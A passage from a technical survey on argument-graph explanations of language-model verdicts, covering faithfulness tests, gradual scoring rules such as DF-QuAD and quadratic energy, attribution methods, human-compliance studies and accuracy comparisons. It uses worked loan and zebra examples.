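Some evidence on self-explanations is positive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other language models predict its behavior. The explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. They therefore contain real information about the model's decisions, and replacing them with chains of thought led to the same conclusion. Even for the best models, however, the explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

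This kind of test would suit argument graphs well. If a graph shows the real reasons for refusing one applicant, it should help people predict what the system will do with a similar applicant. The graph in the postcode example would not help them predict this.

### A formal test of whether the arguments fit the output

Some unfaithful graphs give themselves away because the arguments do not fit the model's confidence. If a model is 99 percent sure that a claim is false and its explanation consists of one weak argument with a strong objection to it, something is missing. Kotonya and Toni (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification*, turn this idea into a definition. They call an argumentative explanation *dialectically faithful* if it meets three conditions:

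- When the model gives its output with top confidence, no argument in the graph contradicts the conclusion of an argument for that output.
- When confidence is high, the arguments for the output are stronger than their attackers.
- When confidence is low, either all the arguments for the output are weak, or a stronger argument contradicts one of them.

A second definition, *acceptability*, applies to frameworks that accept or reject arguments outright. When confidence in the output is high, the arguments for it must belong to a set that counters every attack on its members (Dung's notion of defence). When confidence is low, at least one attack must not be countered.

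Suppose a network predicts that a borrower will repay, and a graph gives steady income as the reason, with missed payments attacking it. If the network is highly confident, this graph is not acceptable, because nothing in it counters the attack. Adding the bank error, which attacks the missed payments, makes it acceptable. If the network is barely confident, the original graph is acceptable and the one with the bank error is not, because it makes the case for repayment look stronger than the network's confidence indicates.

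Kotonya and Toni also propose a numerical version, but it needs a correction. For each argument for the output, it calculates the share of attackers that are themselves attacked, then divides the sum of these shares by the total number of arguments in the graph. A confident prediction should score 1. The loan graph with the bank error has three arguments. Only one is directly for the output, and its single attacker is itself attacked, so the graph scores 1/3 even though that argument is fully defended. Dividing instead by the number of arguments for the output would fix this, provided there is also a rule for arguments with no attackers.

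We can use the definitions to detect a bad explanation, but not to confirm that an explanation is good. A model could produce its output first and then generate strong arguments whenever it was confident, and every resulting graph would satisfy the definitions. The explanation of the guitar picture in the study by Albini and colleagues would also satisfy them, at least for confident predictions, because its designers left all attacks out of the graph.

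An ArgLLM passes the test almost automatically if the claim's strength is used as the confidence, because the graph determines both. The test becomes informative when the graph is compared with the confidence the model states when asked directly. A large gap would mean that the stated confidence depends on something missing from the arguments. Kotonya and Toni present no experiments, so it remains an open question how often real explanations fail.

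They also ask that explanations contain no circles of attack or support, since an argument that ultimately supports itself is not grounded in evidence. ArgRAG fails this requirement whenever two retrieved passages support each other.

### Who checks the graph

Every method that starts from generated text also assumes that the graph is correct, including its labels for supports and attacks. In the loan example, B (the bank error) attacks A (the missed payments). If a model mislabelled this attack as a support, the calculation would still be faithful to the graph, but A would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and the claim would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

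Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, point out that systems of this kind compute verdicts from unchecked base scores and attack or support labels. Where designers do add a check, it is usually another language model. To test how reliable such a reviewer is, they took human-annotated argument graphs of 112 short texts and damaged copies of them by removing a required field, duplicating an identifier, adding a link to a nonexistent node, or creating a circle of supports. The reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, examined each of the 404 damaged graphs and the 112 originals three times.

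The language model detected between 96 and 100 percent of each of the four kinds of damage. But it also flagged the structure of 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs, and for 6.2 percent of them it gave different results on identical requests. A simple program finds all the damage without false alarms in about a millisecond, compared with almost three seconds for the language model.

Many of the false alarms involved exceptions, which are premises that block an argument. The reviewer objected to 13.8 percent of the graphs with an exception and 5.6 percent of those without. In some cases it had read an exception as a premise that supports the argument, which is the same mistake as mislabelling the bank error.

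False alarms can reduce faithfulness as well as add cost. In Glassbox, the model rewrites a map when the judges reject it. If they reject a map that accurately recorded the model's stated reasoning, the new map may look better but be less accurate.

Bąba and Chudziak recommend checking argument graphs in layers. Exact programs would test the structure of every graph, and a solver would then test whether the main claim survives the attacks on it. A language model would check only what is left, such as whether an argument matches the source text. They have not built the solver layer, and their evidence comes from one reviewer and graphs of three to ten nodes. None of the layers would establish that a score of 0.6 was right, or that nothing else affected the model's answer.

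### Tests that would decide the matter

Researchers usually test an explanation by changing what it cites and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses two such measures. *Comprehensiveness* measures how often the prediction changes when the most important parts of the input are removed, and *sufficiency* measures whether those parts alone preserve it. To compare explanation methods fairly, the researchers remove the same number of words for each method and include a baseline that removes words at random.

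Inside an ArgLLM's graph, this test would be empty. Deleting an argument changes the claim by exactly the amount DF-QuAD dictates, whether or not the argument had anything to do with the model's opinion. A useful test has to intervene before the graph exists or outside it:

- **Change something the arguments do not mention.** Add a hint, or swap one postcode for another, and compare the graphs. If the scores move, an unstated factor is influencing the verdict.
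- **Replace one argument and let the model continue.** *LIFT* (2025) does this with chains of thought. It replaces one step, has the model write the rest again, and measures how much less likely the original answer has become. In Glassbox, one could alter a map and see whether the reply follows it.
- **Compare the scores with the model's direct answer.** Have independent raters score the same arguments without knowing that answer. If the model scores arguments on its own side higher than they do, it is favouring a verdict.
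- **Switch off neurons.** For an extracted graph, silence the original neurons behind one argument and check whether the output moves as the graph predicts. The two SpArX measures only compare activity and do not intervene in it.

Researchers have done parts of this. The paraphrase experiment changed the wording of arguments, and Peacock and colleagues intervened in the original network by transferring new weights to it, with mixed results. Nowak and colleagues have planned but not yet run perturbation tests of their maps. The postcode or hint test would probably be the most informative for an ArgLLM, because it directly addresses the central objection and needs no access to the model's internals.

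Such tests are harder to interpret for language models than for small classifiers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives two reasons. A model may have learned the answer during training, so its prediction stays the same when researchers remove the cited text, and the explanation looks unfaithful. Altered text can also look unnatural and trigger a different behaviour, such as a refusal. The common tests also assume that each part of the input contributes independently, but arguments often do not. Two supporting arguments, each with a strength of 0.9, combine to 0.99, so removing either one barely affects the claim, even if together they decided it.

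Looking inside the language model could avoid some of these problems. *Latent Debate* (2025) builds a QBAF from the model's internal activity while it classifies a statement as true or false. Each node is one word fragment at one layer of the network, and the analysis concentrates on the last few fragments of the prompt, by which point the model has processed the whole statement. A gradual semantics then combines the nodes into a prediction of "true" or "false". This QBAF is a stand-in for the model, so its outputs and internal steps need the same tests as those of SpArX. Its nodes are also not sentences, so somebody would still have to work out whether any of them corresponds to an argument the model has written.

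## How far the explanation depends on the scoring rule

Getting an answer from an argument graph with base scores also requires choosing a gradual semantics, the rule that turns the graph into strengths. ArgLLM-App lets its users choose from three. Even in the small loan example, DF-QuAD gives the claim "this applicant will repay" a score of 0.75, while quadratic energy, the rule that ArgRAG uses, gives it 0.55 from the same arguments, edges and base scores. A lender who requires 0.6 would therefore approve the loan under DF-QuAD but refuse it under quadratic energy.

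### The loan application under quadratic energy

Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, explains quadratic energy as a balance of three forces. Attackers push an argument's strength $s$ towards 0, supporters push it towards 1, and its base score $\tau$ pulls it back. The strengths start at the base scores and then change according to

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \tau - s + (1-\tau)\,h(E) - \tau\,h(-E).$$

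As in ArgRAG, $E$ is the supporters' total strength minus the attackers', and $h(x)$ is $x^2/(1+x^2)$ for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise. At equilibrium, the left side is 0 and the equation becomes ArgRAG's formula. In a graph without cycles, one can compute the strengths from the leaves upwards, without simulation.

In the loan example, the bank error (B) has strength 0.5 and attacks the missed payments (A). Since $h(0.5) = 0.2$, A loses a fifth of its base score:

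$$\sigma(A) = 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.48.$$

The steady income (S) keeps its 0.8, so the claim has $E = 0.8 - 0.48 = 0.32$. Since $h(0.32)$ is about 0.093, the claim ends at

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.093 \approx 0.55.$$

The gap between 0.55 and 0.75 arises mostly because quadratic energy reduces the effect of small leads. A lead of 0.5 moves a score 20 percent of the way to the end of the scale, where DF-QuAD would move it 50 percent. This happens at A, which the bank error therefore weakens less than under DF-QuAD, and again at the claim, where the effect is larger. Even if A had fallen to 0.3, as it does under DF-QuAD, the claim would reach only 0.60.

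Because the strengths change gradually, one can also plot them over time to see changes that the final score alone would not show. In Potyka's example about a company's shares, the score for selling first rises because one expert warns about research costs, then falls as other experts' objections weaken that warning.

### Many weak arguments against one strong one

Han and colleagues write DF-QuAD and quadratic energy as the same update with two replaceable parts. One part combines the attackers and supporters, and the other sets how far the result moves the base score. DF-QuAD combines by multiplication, which keeps each side's total from exceeding 1, while quadratic energy adds, so a side's total can grow without limit.

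The choice of scoring rule can reverse a verdict. Suppose a claim with a base score of 0.5 has three supporters of strength 0.4 and one attacker of strength 0.9. Under DF-QuAD, the supporters combine to $1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$, less than the attacker's 0.9, so the claim falls to 0.44. Under quadratic energy, they add up to 1.2, more than 0.9, so the claim rises to 0.54. In *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation*, Doder, Amgoud and Vesic use the term *compensation* for the question of how many weak arguments it takes to make up for a strong one, and they treat the answer as a setting for the designer to choose.

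DF-QuAD also saturates when arguments accumulate. With ten supporters and five attackers, all of strength 0.5, the two sides combine to 0.999 and 0.969. These are almost equal, so the claim's strength rises only from 0.5 to 0.515. Quadratic energy adds the strengths on each side, which gives the supporters a lead of 2.5 and raises the claim to 0.93.

The better rule depends on where the arguments come from. Ten independent witnesses should probably count for more than five. But a language model can easily make the same point three times in different words, and adding strengths then raises the score more for that repetition. Replacing one supporter of strength 0.5 with three copies raises a neutral claim's score by 0.25 under quadratic energy and by 0.19 under DF-QuAD.

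Saturation also limits how far attackers can lower the claim's strength. In the loan example, S has strength 0.8 and the attackers' combined strength cannot exceed 1, so it can exceed S's by at most 0.2. Under DF-QuAD, the claim's strength therefore cannot fall below 0.40, however many attackers the lender adds. If S had strength 1, the claim could never fall below its base score of 0.5, and a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 could never refuse the loan.

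### How researchers compare the rules

There is no set of correct scores to test a rule against, so researchers compare rules by the general principles they satisfy. In *Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, Amgoud and Ben-Naim introduced a set of principles for graphs with base scores, attacks and supports. Under one of these, *directionality*, an argument affects only the arguments that can be reached through its outgoing edges. Potyka points out that this separates gradual semantics from probability, where evidence usually changes beliefs in both directions.

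Alfano and colleagues check four established scoring rules against twelve principles. The rules are DF-QuAD, quadratic energy, the Euler-based rule and Potyka's logistic rule, which is the formula of an artificial neuron. All four satisfy six of the principles. The table shows the other six.

| Principle | What it demands | Rules that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Fewer attackers, more supporters or a higher base score never make an argument weaker | DF-QuAD |
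| Reinforcement | A weaker attacker or a stronger supporter helps | DF-QuAD |
| Weakening | If the attackers are stronger, the argument ends below its base score | DF-QuAD |
| Strengthening | If the supporters are stronger, it ends above its base score | DF-QuAD |
| Duality | Attacks and supports have mirror-image effects | Euler-based |
| Open-mindedness | Enough evidence can bring any argument close to 0 or 1 | DF-QuAD, Euler-based, logistic |

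DF-QuAD's failures here are less serious than they appear. It fails weakening and strengthening when arguments have strength 1. For example, if two attackers and one supporter all have strength 1, each side combines to 1 and the claim keeps its base score, although the attackers outnumber the supporter. It fails monotonicity only in a strict version, which requires every extra attacker to lower the claim's strength. DF-QuAD satisfies monotonicity as Alfano and colleagues word it, and the guarantee that a user's correction never moves the claim's strength in the wrong direction depends on this.

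Sources disagree about whether DF-QuAD is open-minded. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) counts it as open-minded because the second part of DF-QuAD's formula can reach 0 and 1. Spieler, Potyka and Staab (2021), in *Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Genetic Algorithms*, say it is not, because their test is whether adding attackers one after another will eventually bring an argument to 0. The loan claim's floor of 0.40 shows that DF-QuAD fails that test. The logistic rule is open-minded apart from Potyka's exception for base scores of exactly 0 or 1, but the Euler-based rule cannot lower a claim below the square of its base score, so a claim that starts at 0.5 never falls below 0.25.

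In graphs with cycles, the strengths may never settle. According to the 2018 technical report, the known guarantees that they will settle apply to rules that limit how far a score can move, so a designer who chooses an open-minded rule gives up those guarantees. This trade-off doesn't arise when the graphs are trees, like those of an ArgLLM.

### The double-rectified-linear rule

Quadratic energy satisfies all twelve principles, but Alfano and colleagues still criticize it. If a claim has a base score of 1 and two attackers of strength 1, quadratic energy gives it a score of 0.2. If a thousand supporters and a thousand more attackers are added, all of strength 1, the two sides are almost even, but the score is still 0.2 because the difference between them is still 2.

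Their 2026 proposal divides the difference by the amount of argument on the two sides. Let $p$ be the total strength of the supporters and $n$ that of the attackers. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is

$$\delta = \frac{(p-n)\,|p-n|}{q(p,n)}, \qquad \sigma = \min\!\big(1,\ \max(0,\ \tau + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\,\delta)\big).$$

The designer chooses whether $q$ is the larger of $p$ and $n$ or their sum. If there are no attackers or supporters, $\delta$ is 0. $\gamma$, normally 1, sets how much the other arguments count relative to the base score. The name comes from the function that cuts the result off at both ends, a two-sided version of the rectified linear unit (ReLU) used in neural networks. With the thousand extra arguments on each side, the claim's score in the example returns almost to 1.

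The loan application comes out differently again:

| Rule | Strength of A | Score of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Double-rectified-linear, $q$ = larger side | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Double-rectified-linear, $q$ = sum | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Logistic | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Euler-based | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Every rule scores the claim above 0.5 because the supporting side is stronger under each. If the lender instead used the three verdicts of inference-time argumentation, where "true" requires a score of 2/3, the claim would be true under DF-QuAD and uncertain under the other rules.

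Alfano and colleagues prove that the new rule satisfies the twelve principles, but it has a sharp cut-off of its own. A single attacker of strength 1 reduces a neutral claim's score to 0, after which further attackers have no effect. An attacker of strength only 0.4 reduces an argument with a base score of 0.2 to 0, whereas DF-QuAD would leave it at 0.12. Their case for the rule also relies on their intuitions about small graphs and on tests with artificial graphs. They have not yet tested whether its scores lead to more accurate verdicts or seem more reasonable to other people.

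They also say that existing rules can give opposite results. Their evidence is a four-argument debate whose main claim scores 0.19 under DF-QuAD and, they report, 0.62 under the logistic rule. The second figure is a mistake, since the formula in their paper gives 0.35. Opposite results do occur, as with the three weak supporters and one strong attacker, but not in this debate.

### Picking out the main reasons

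A system that shows only the main arguments in a large graph usually picks those with the largest attributions. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, compare several ways of computing these numbers. Three of them are:

- **Removal.** Delete the argument, score the graph again, and record how much the claim's score had depended on it.
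- **Gradient.** Change the argument's base score very slightly and record how fast the claim's score responds.
- **Shapley value.** Add the arguments one at a time, record how much the claim changes when this one arrives, and average over every possible order.

Under DF-QuAD, deleting S takes the loan claim from 0.75 to 0.35, so its removal attribution is +0.40. For the gradients, it helps to write the claim's score as one formula in the base scores:

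$$\sigma = 0.5 + 0.5\,\big(\tau_S - \tau_A(1 - \tau_B)\big).$$

The derivative with respect to $\tau_B$ is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$, and the others are calculated the same way. For the Shapley values, S adds 0.40 whatever is already present. A subtracts 0.30 if it is added before B and 0.15 if it is added after, which averages to −0.225. B adds 0.15 if A is already present and nothing otherwise, which averages to 0.075.

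| Argument | Removal, DF-QuAD | Gradient, DF-QuAD | Shapley, DF-QuAD | Removal, quadratic energy | Gradient, quadratic energy | Shapley, quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: steady income | +0.40 | +0.50 | +0.400 | +0.14 | +0.26 | +0.17 |
| A: missed payments | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.225 | −0.15 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| B: bank error | +0.15 | +0.30 | +0.075 | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.02 |

Suppose the lender shows the applicant only the two most important arguments. Under DF-QuAD, the steady income is one of them by every method. The other is the bank error by gradient and the missed payments by Shapley value, which gives them three times the weight of the bank error. By removal, the two are tied. If the scoring rule is quadratic energy instead, removal ranks the missed payments slightly above the steady income, so the main reason changes from one in the applicant's favour to one against.

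None of these figures is wrong, because the methods answer different questions. Kampik and colleagues make this precise with principles for attributions:

- *Counterfactuality* requires the sign to match what happens when the argument is deleted. Only removal satisfies it in every graph without cycles.
- *Local faithfulness* requires the sign to match the effect of a small change in the base score. Only the gradient satisfies it.
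- *Quantitative contribution existence* requires the attributions to add up to the total change in the claim. Only Shapley values satisfy it.

In the loan example, the Shapley values sum to 0.25, which equals the claim's gain over its base score of 0.5. The removal attributions sum to 0.40 because deleting either A or B cancels the bank error's effect, so removal counts the relation between them twice.

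Removal and gradients can also miss the reasons altogether under DF-QuAD, because it saturates. Suppose two attackers of strength 1 lower a neutral claim to 0. Deleting either one leaves the claim at 0, and so does a small change to either score, so both methods give both attackers an attribution of 0. Shapley values give each −0.25. Under quadratic energy, removal and gradients never give every reason an attribution of 0 when the claim has moved.

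Different methods can give an argument's contribution opposite signs if the argument reaches the claim by several paths. In an example from Kampik and colleagues, one argument strengthens a supporter and two attackers of the claim. As the argument's base score rises from 0 to 0.5, the claim's score falls from 0.5 to 0.375, then climbs back to 0.5 as the base score rises to 1. At a base score of 0.7, removing the argument would raise the claim's score, so it counts against the claim under the removal method. The gradient there is positive, so it counts in favour under the gradient method. This cannot happen in a tree, where every argument is either pro or con.

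For graphs with several paths, researchers also use *relation attributions*, such as the edge scores in the study by Peacock and colleagues. These would add nothing in the loan example, because each argument has one outgoing edge, so deleting the edge affects the claim in the same way as deleting the argument. But if the applicant's temporary posting abroad both weakened the argument about income and made a bank error more likely, a single score for the posting would combine the two effects, while scores for its two edges would show each effect separately.

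Shapley values would often be the natural choice for a report to an applicant, since they account for the whole change. However, calculating them directly requires scoring the graph for every subset of its arguments, and the number of subsets doubles with each argument added. The largest tree in ArgLLM-App has 73 nodes and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ such subsets, so a system has to estimate the values or use a method that needs less computation. It should name the method and the scoring rule next to the reasons it shows.

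### What would have to change

An applicant may care more about what would have changed the result than about which argument weighed most. A *counterfactual explanation* gives new base scores that would bring the claim to a chosen strength. Under DF-QuAD, S would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.3 for the claim to return to 0.5, because S would then exactly balance the missed payments.

Changing A or B alone would not be enough. Raising A to 1 leaves the claim at 0.65, and lowering B to 0 leaves it at 0.60, but raising A to 1 and lowering B to 0.2 brings it to 0.5. Usually more than one set of changes would work, and a system has to choose which to show. The changes needed also depend on the scoring rule. Under quadratic energy, S needs to fall only to 0.48, and raising A to 1 alone is enough. An applicant cannot act on these figures directly, because 0.3 is an argument's score, not an amount of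 income.

Sometimes the result has already changed, and a person wants to know why. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* covers the case where several edits to a graph have reversed the order of two options. In its example, an agent that preferred to sell now prefers to buy, after three changes: a new argument against selling, a higher score for an existing market condition, and a new argument that attacks this condition and supports the argument against selling. The paper separates three kinds of explanation:

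- A *sufficient* explanation would have ended selling's lead by itself. The new argument against selling is one, because it puts buying ahead. The higher score is another, although alone it only makes the two options equal.
- A *counterfactual* explanation is sufficient and, if somebody undoes it while keeping the other edits, also restores the old order. Only the new argument against selling passes this test alone.
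- A *necessary* explanation is a set of edits of which at least one had to happen. Here the set contains the new argument against selling and the higher score.

These would be useful when several people have corrected the same graph, as doctors might with a shared set of guidelines. An ordinary attribution describes only the current graph, so it can't show which correction reversed a recommendation.

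### Why one option and not another

People who ask why a system chose something often have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) explain the difference between two options' scores by computing an argument's attribution to each option and subtracting one from the other. They prove that subtraction is the only way of combining the two attributions that satisfies three reasonable conditions, one of which is that reversing the comparison should reverse the sign.

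In the opening example, an animal has stripes and eats plants. Both features support "zebra". Eating plants supports "horse" and having stripes attacks it, while having stripes supports "tiger" and eating plants attacks it. When every base score is 0.5, DF-QuAD gives zebra a score of 0.875 and the other two 0.5. The stripes should explain why the answer is zebra rather than horse, and the diet should explain why it is zebra rather than tiger.

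The method correctly identifies stripes as the feature that favours zebra over horse, but the contribution it assigns to eating plants depends on the scoring rule. When contributions are measured by removal under DF-QuAD, stripes contribute +0.375 to zebra over horse and eating plants contributes −0.125. The negative score makes eating plants appear to count against zebra, though it supports both animals equally. This happens because of saturation, since zebra already has support from stripes and so gains less from eating plants than horse does. Under quadratic energy, eating plants contributes +0.05. Because the sign can change with the scoring rule, the sign of a small contrastive score does not reliably show whether a feature counts for or against zebra.

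Yin and colleagues also show how a contrast can expose a bias. In the COMPAS criminal records, they changed about 70 percent of African-American defendants' "low" risk labels to "medium" and about 70 percent of their "medium" labels to "high". They then trained a small neural network on the altered data and translated the network into an argument graph. For one defendant rated "medium", race had the smallest gradient of the eight inputs, at −0.0175. When the question was why "medium" and not "low", race had the largest, at 0.2764. This is probably because the relabelling moved defendants both into and out of the middle category, so the effects on "medium" nearly cancel out.

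Across 141 defendants, the average rank of race among the eight inputs rose from 5.16 to 2.62. The researchers had selected these defendants because changing their recorded race from African-American to Caucasian changed the prediction from "medium" to "low". The test therefore shows that contrasts make race more visible where it decides the outcome, but not how often they would wrongly flag race where it doesn't. An auditor would still have to know which comparison to ask for.

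### Whether people reason as the rules do

A scoring rule could satisfy every principle and still give scores that people find strange. In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (2022), Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic tested some of the principles on 98 master's students in Belgrade who had no background in the subject. They gave all the students short texts with two to four arguments and asked them to rate each argument from very weak to very strong. They also showed 57 of the students a graph of the attacks.

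| Principle | What it demands | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Unconnected arguments do not affect each other's ranking | 73% | 89% |
| Anonymity within a task | Arguments in equivalent positions get equal ratings | 72% | 91% |
| Anonymity between tasks | Graphs of the same shape get the same ranking, whatever the topic | 25% | 64% |
| Void precedence | An unattacked argument is stronger than an attacked one | 47% | 73% |
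| Maximality | An unattacked argument has full strength | 39% | 57% |

The figures are average rates of compliance. People without a graph often broke the principles, and the graph improved compliance with all of them. But the experiment used only attacks and no base scores, so it provides little evidence about DF-QuAD or quadratic energy. Neither satisfies maximality, for example, because both leave an unattacked argument at its base score. If anything, the participants' reluctance to give every unattacked argument the maximum score supports the use of base scores.

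Later results on graphs are less encouraging. In *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) tested *simple reinstatement* on 1,048 people in the UK and the US. Under this principle, if C attacks B and B attacks A, then C should be at least as strong as A, and A stronger than B. In one version, A is that it will not rain today, B is that there are clouds, and C is that clouds of this type don't produce rain. Only 10 to 17 percent of people gave ratings that fit the principle, and showing them the graph made no significant difference.

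The bank error in the loan example depends on the same idea, that answering an objection restores the claim, so the result is a warning for anyone who expects users to find such graphs obvious. It is not conclusive, because each person rated only one set of arguments, without training and in under two minutes on average, and A was a bare assertion that people could reasonably rate low. A QBAF can represent such an assertion with a low base score, which may leave the defended claim weaker than its attacker.

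*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) reports two experiments. The second partly replicated the benefit of graphs, but the benefit did not extend to newly added principles, and participants again had difficulty with simple reinstatement. A brief tutorial improved performance on several principles. People who saw no graph did better if they had to draw one. Interfaces that only display a finished graph may therefore be less useful than those that ask users to draw it.

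The *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019) found that, among rules that simply accept or reject arguments, the grounded set and CF2 predicted people's answers better than the others tested. There is no comparable test of DF-QuAD against quadratic energy here, although it would be simple to run one by showing people graphs on which the two disagree.

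People also disagree about the graph itself, before any scoring rule is applied. In one dialogue from *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), no more than half of the participants at any step identified all the relations the researchers had intended, and only 30 percent did at the last step. If a user and the system score a claim differently, they may be scoring different graphs.

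### Whether language models rank arguments as a rule does

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave four language models from 2024 the text of debates without the graphs and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. They compared the rankings with those of QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, with every base score set to 0.5. For short online debates, the average correlation was 0.11 with a plain prompt, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It rose to 0.46 when the prompt included three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. On the jury debates from the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the correlation with the same prompt was 0.43 for an act with 11 arguments, but 0.28 for an act with 33 and 0.33 for an act with 39.

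The low figures do not show that the models judged badly. With equal base scores, QuAD ranks arguments only by their place in the graph, so a model that ranked a foolish but unanswered argument low would score worse. Sanayei and colleagues justify QuAD as a standard by saying that its principles match human judgement, but the experiment they cite, run in 2022 with the Belgrade students, tested neither supports nor QuAD itself. The models are also more than two years old, and current ones may well rank the arguments differently.

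In an ArgLLM, replacing the model's overall judgement of a debate with a formula's output can change which arguments win, even when their text stays the same.

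## What accuracy is lost when answers are computed from arguments

People can check and correct a verdict computed from arguments, but this is less useful if the verdict is wrong more often. Freedman and colleagues report that ArgLLMs are about as accurate as the same models reasoning step by step, so in their view the explanation sacrifices little accuracy. The objection is that a language model contains far more information about a claim than it can put into a few sentences, and the rest of that information can't affect a verdict computed only from the scores of two sentences.

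Researchers can measure the loss of accuracy by having the same model judge the same claims directly and through arguments. In most of these comparisons, the loss depends on whether the calculation includes the model's own opinion of the claim.

### The first results

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, the strongest being GPT-4o mini. They used three datasets of 500 claims each, half of them true, so guessing would get 50 percent. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. The table averages their accuracy figures over the seven models, with one supporting and one attacking argument per claim.

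| Dataset | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Arguments, neutral claim | Arguments, model also scores the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim | 72% | 74% | 67% | 74% |
| StrategyClaim | 66% | 68% | 60% | 66% |
| MedClaim | 60% | 62% | 55% | 58% |

Accuracy is five to seven points lower when the answer is computed from the arguments alone than when the model answers directly. Most of this loss disappears if the model also scores the claim.

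A further test on MedClaim with GPT-4o, a larger model, shows why. GPT-4o was 85 percent accurate when asked directly, 83 percent with arguments plus its own score for the claim, and 74 percent with arguments and a neutral score. When Freedman and colleagues asked only for its confidence in each claim and counted anything above 50 percent as "true", accuracy was 82 percent. Adding the two arguments to the model's own score therefore gained one point, or five claims out of 500. The arguments may have corrected more verdicts than that, but if so, they must have spoiled almost as many others. Nearly all the accuracy came from the model's own score, which the graph does not explain.

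The arguments still carry information. When its verdict rested on one layer of arguments alone, GPT-4o was 74 percent accurate on these claims, 24 points better than guessing, and a second layer added two points. GPT-4o's direct answers were 35 points better than guessing. Relying on one layer of arguments therefore lowered its accuracy about as much as switching to GPT-4o mini, which also got 74 percent when answering directly.

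Stronger models tended to lose more accuracy. On StrategyClaim, Gemma 7B scored 55 percent when answering directly and 56 percent when its answers were computed from arguments, while GPT-4o mini fell from 77 to 66 percent and GPT-3.5-turbo from 73 to 56. A model that is barely more accurate than guessing has little accuracy to lose, so averages that include weak models probably understate the loss for strong ones. Freedman and colleagues suggest that even powerful models may be fairly poor at writing and scoring arguments without training for it.

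### Misconceptions and medical facts

In MArgE, three small models write the arguments and GPT-4o mini scores them. With a neutral claim and one layer of arguments, its accuracy was 71.5 percent on TruthfulClaim, 69.5 on StrategyClaim and 58.0 on MedClaim. Ng and colleagues compare these figures with the small models' own answers, and MArgE beats all three models on the first two datasets. But GPT-4o mini alone got 80.2, 79.4 and 76.0 percent, so MArgE loses 9 to 18 points compared with the strongest model in the system. The argument format does not account for all of this loss, because GPT-4o mini cannot score a decisive argument that the small models never write.

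Having GPT-4o mini also score the claim raised accuracy by 13 points on average, far more than any other design choice. With this scoring and two layers of arguments, MArgE reached 83.7, 80.4 and 73.3 percent accuracy.

*ARGORA* extends the comparison to multiple-choice questions. Three copies of a model propose answers, so the candidates include the model's direct answers. The copies then argue about them, and ARGORA selects the answer with the highest strength. With GPT-4o mini and DF-QuAD, ARGORA beat the best of four simpler methods on four of seven tests, tied on one and lost on two. The strongest of these methods take a majority vote over three answers, the same as the number of copies in ARGORA, but they use less computation because ARGORA also has the model write reviews and rebuttals and score every argument.

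All three systems ran GPT-4o mini on questions from the same two sets, one about common misconceptions and one from medical exams. The table shows how many points each system gained or lost compared with the best non-argumentative result for GPT-4o mini in the same study.

| System | Misconceptions | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM, one layer, claim scored | +2 | −3 |
| MArgE, two layers, claim scored | +3.5 | −2.7 |
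| ARGORA | +5.6 | −1.0 |

Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they point the same way in all three studies. One plausible reason is that a model's first answer often repeats a popular belief, and writing out the case against it exposes the mistake. Medical questions more often depend on a fact that the model either learned in training or didn't, and arguing about them adds noise.

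Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with a debate that GPT-4o mini reads and judges. The debate's accuracy depended heavily on which model spoke first and which side each model took. For one pair of models on TruthfulClaim, it ranged from 59.4 to 84.2 percent, while MArgE got about 82 percent with the same pair. With two layers of arguments, MArgE beat every version of the debate on the other two datasets. So a formula can weigh arguments at least as well as a model that reads them, although here the formula also used GPT-4o mini's rating of the claim.

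### Training the scores

Inference-time argumentation is a stricter test because the claim's score always starts at 0.5. Freedman and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-8B on two datasets labelled "true", "false" or "uncertain", so random guessing gets 33 percent. One is a balanced set of 750 claims, and the other has 1,746 real-world claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC. Most of the AVeriTeC claims are false, so the figures for that dataset average the accuracy on the three labels.

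| System | Balanced set | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, fine-tuned on labelled claims | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, prompted scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, scorer trained on verdicts (GPT-5 arguments) | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments, scorer trained with both penalties (GPT-5 arguments) | 58.4% | 46.6% |
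| Arguments, scorer trained with both penalties (Qwen arguments) | 59.0% | 47.1% |

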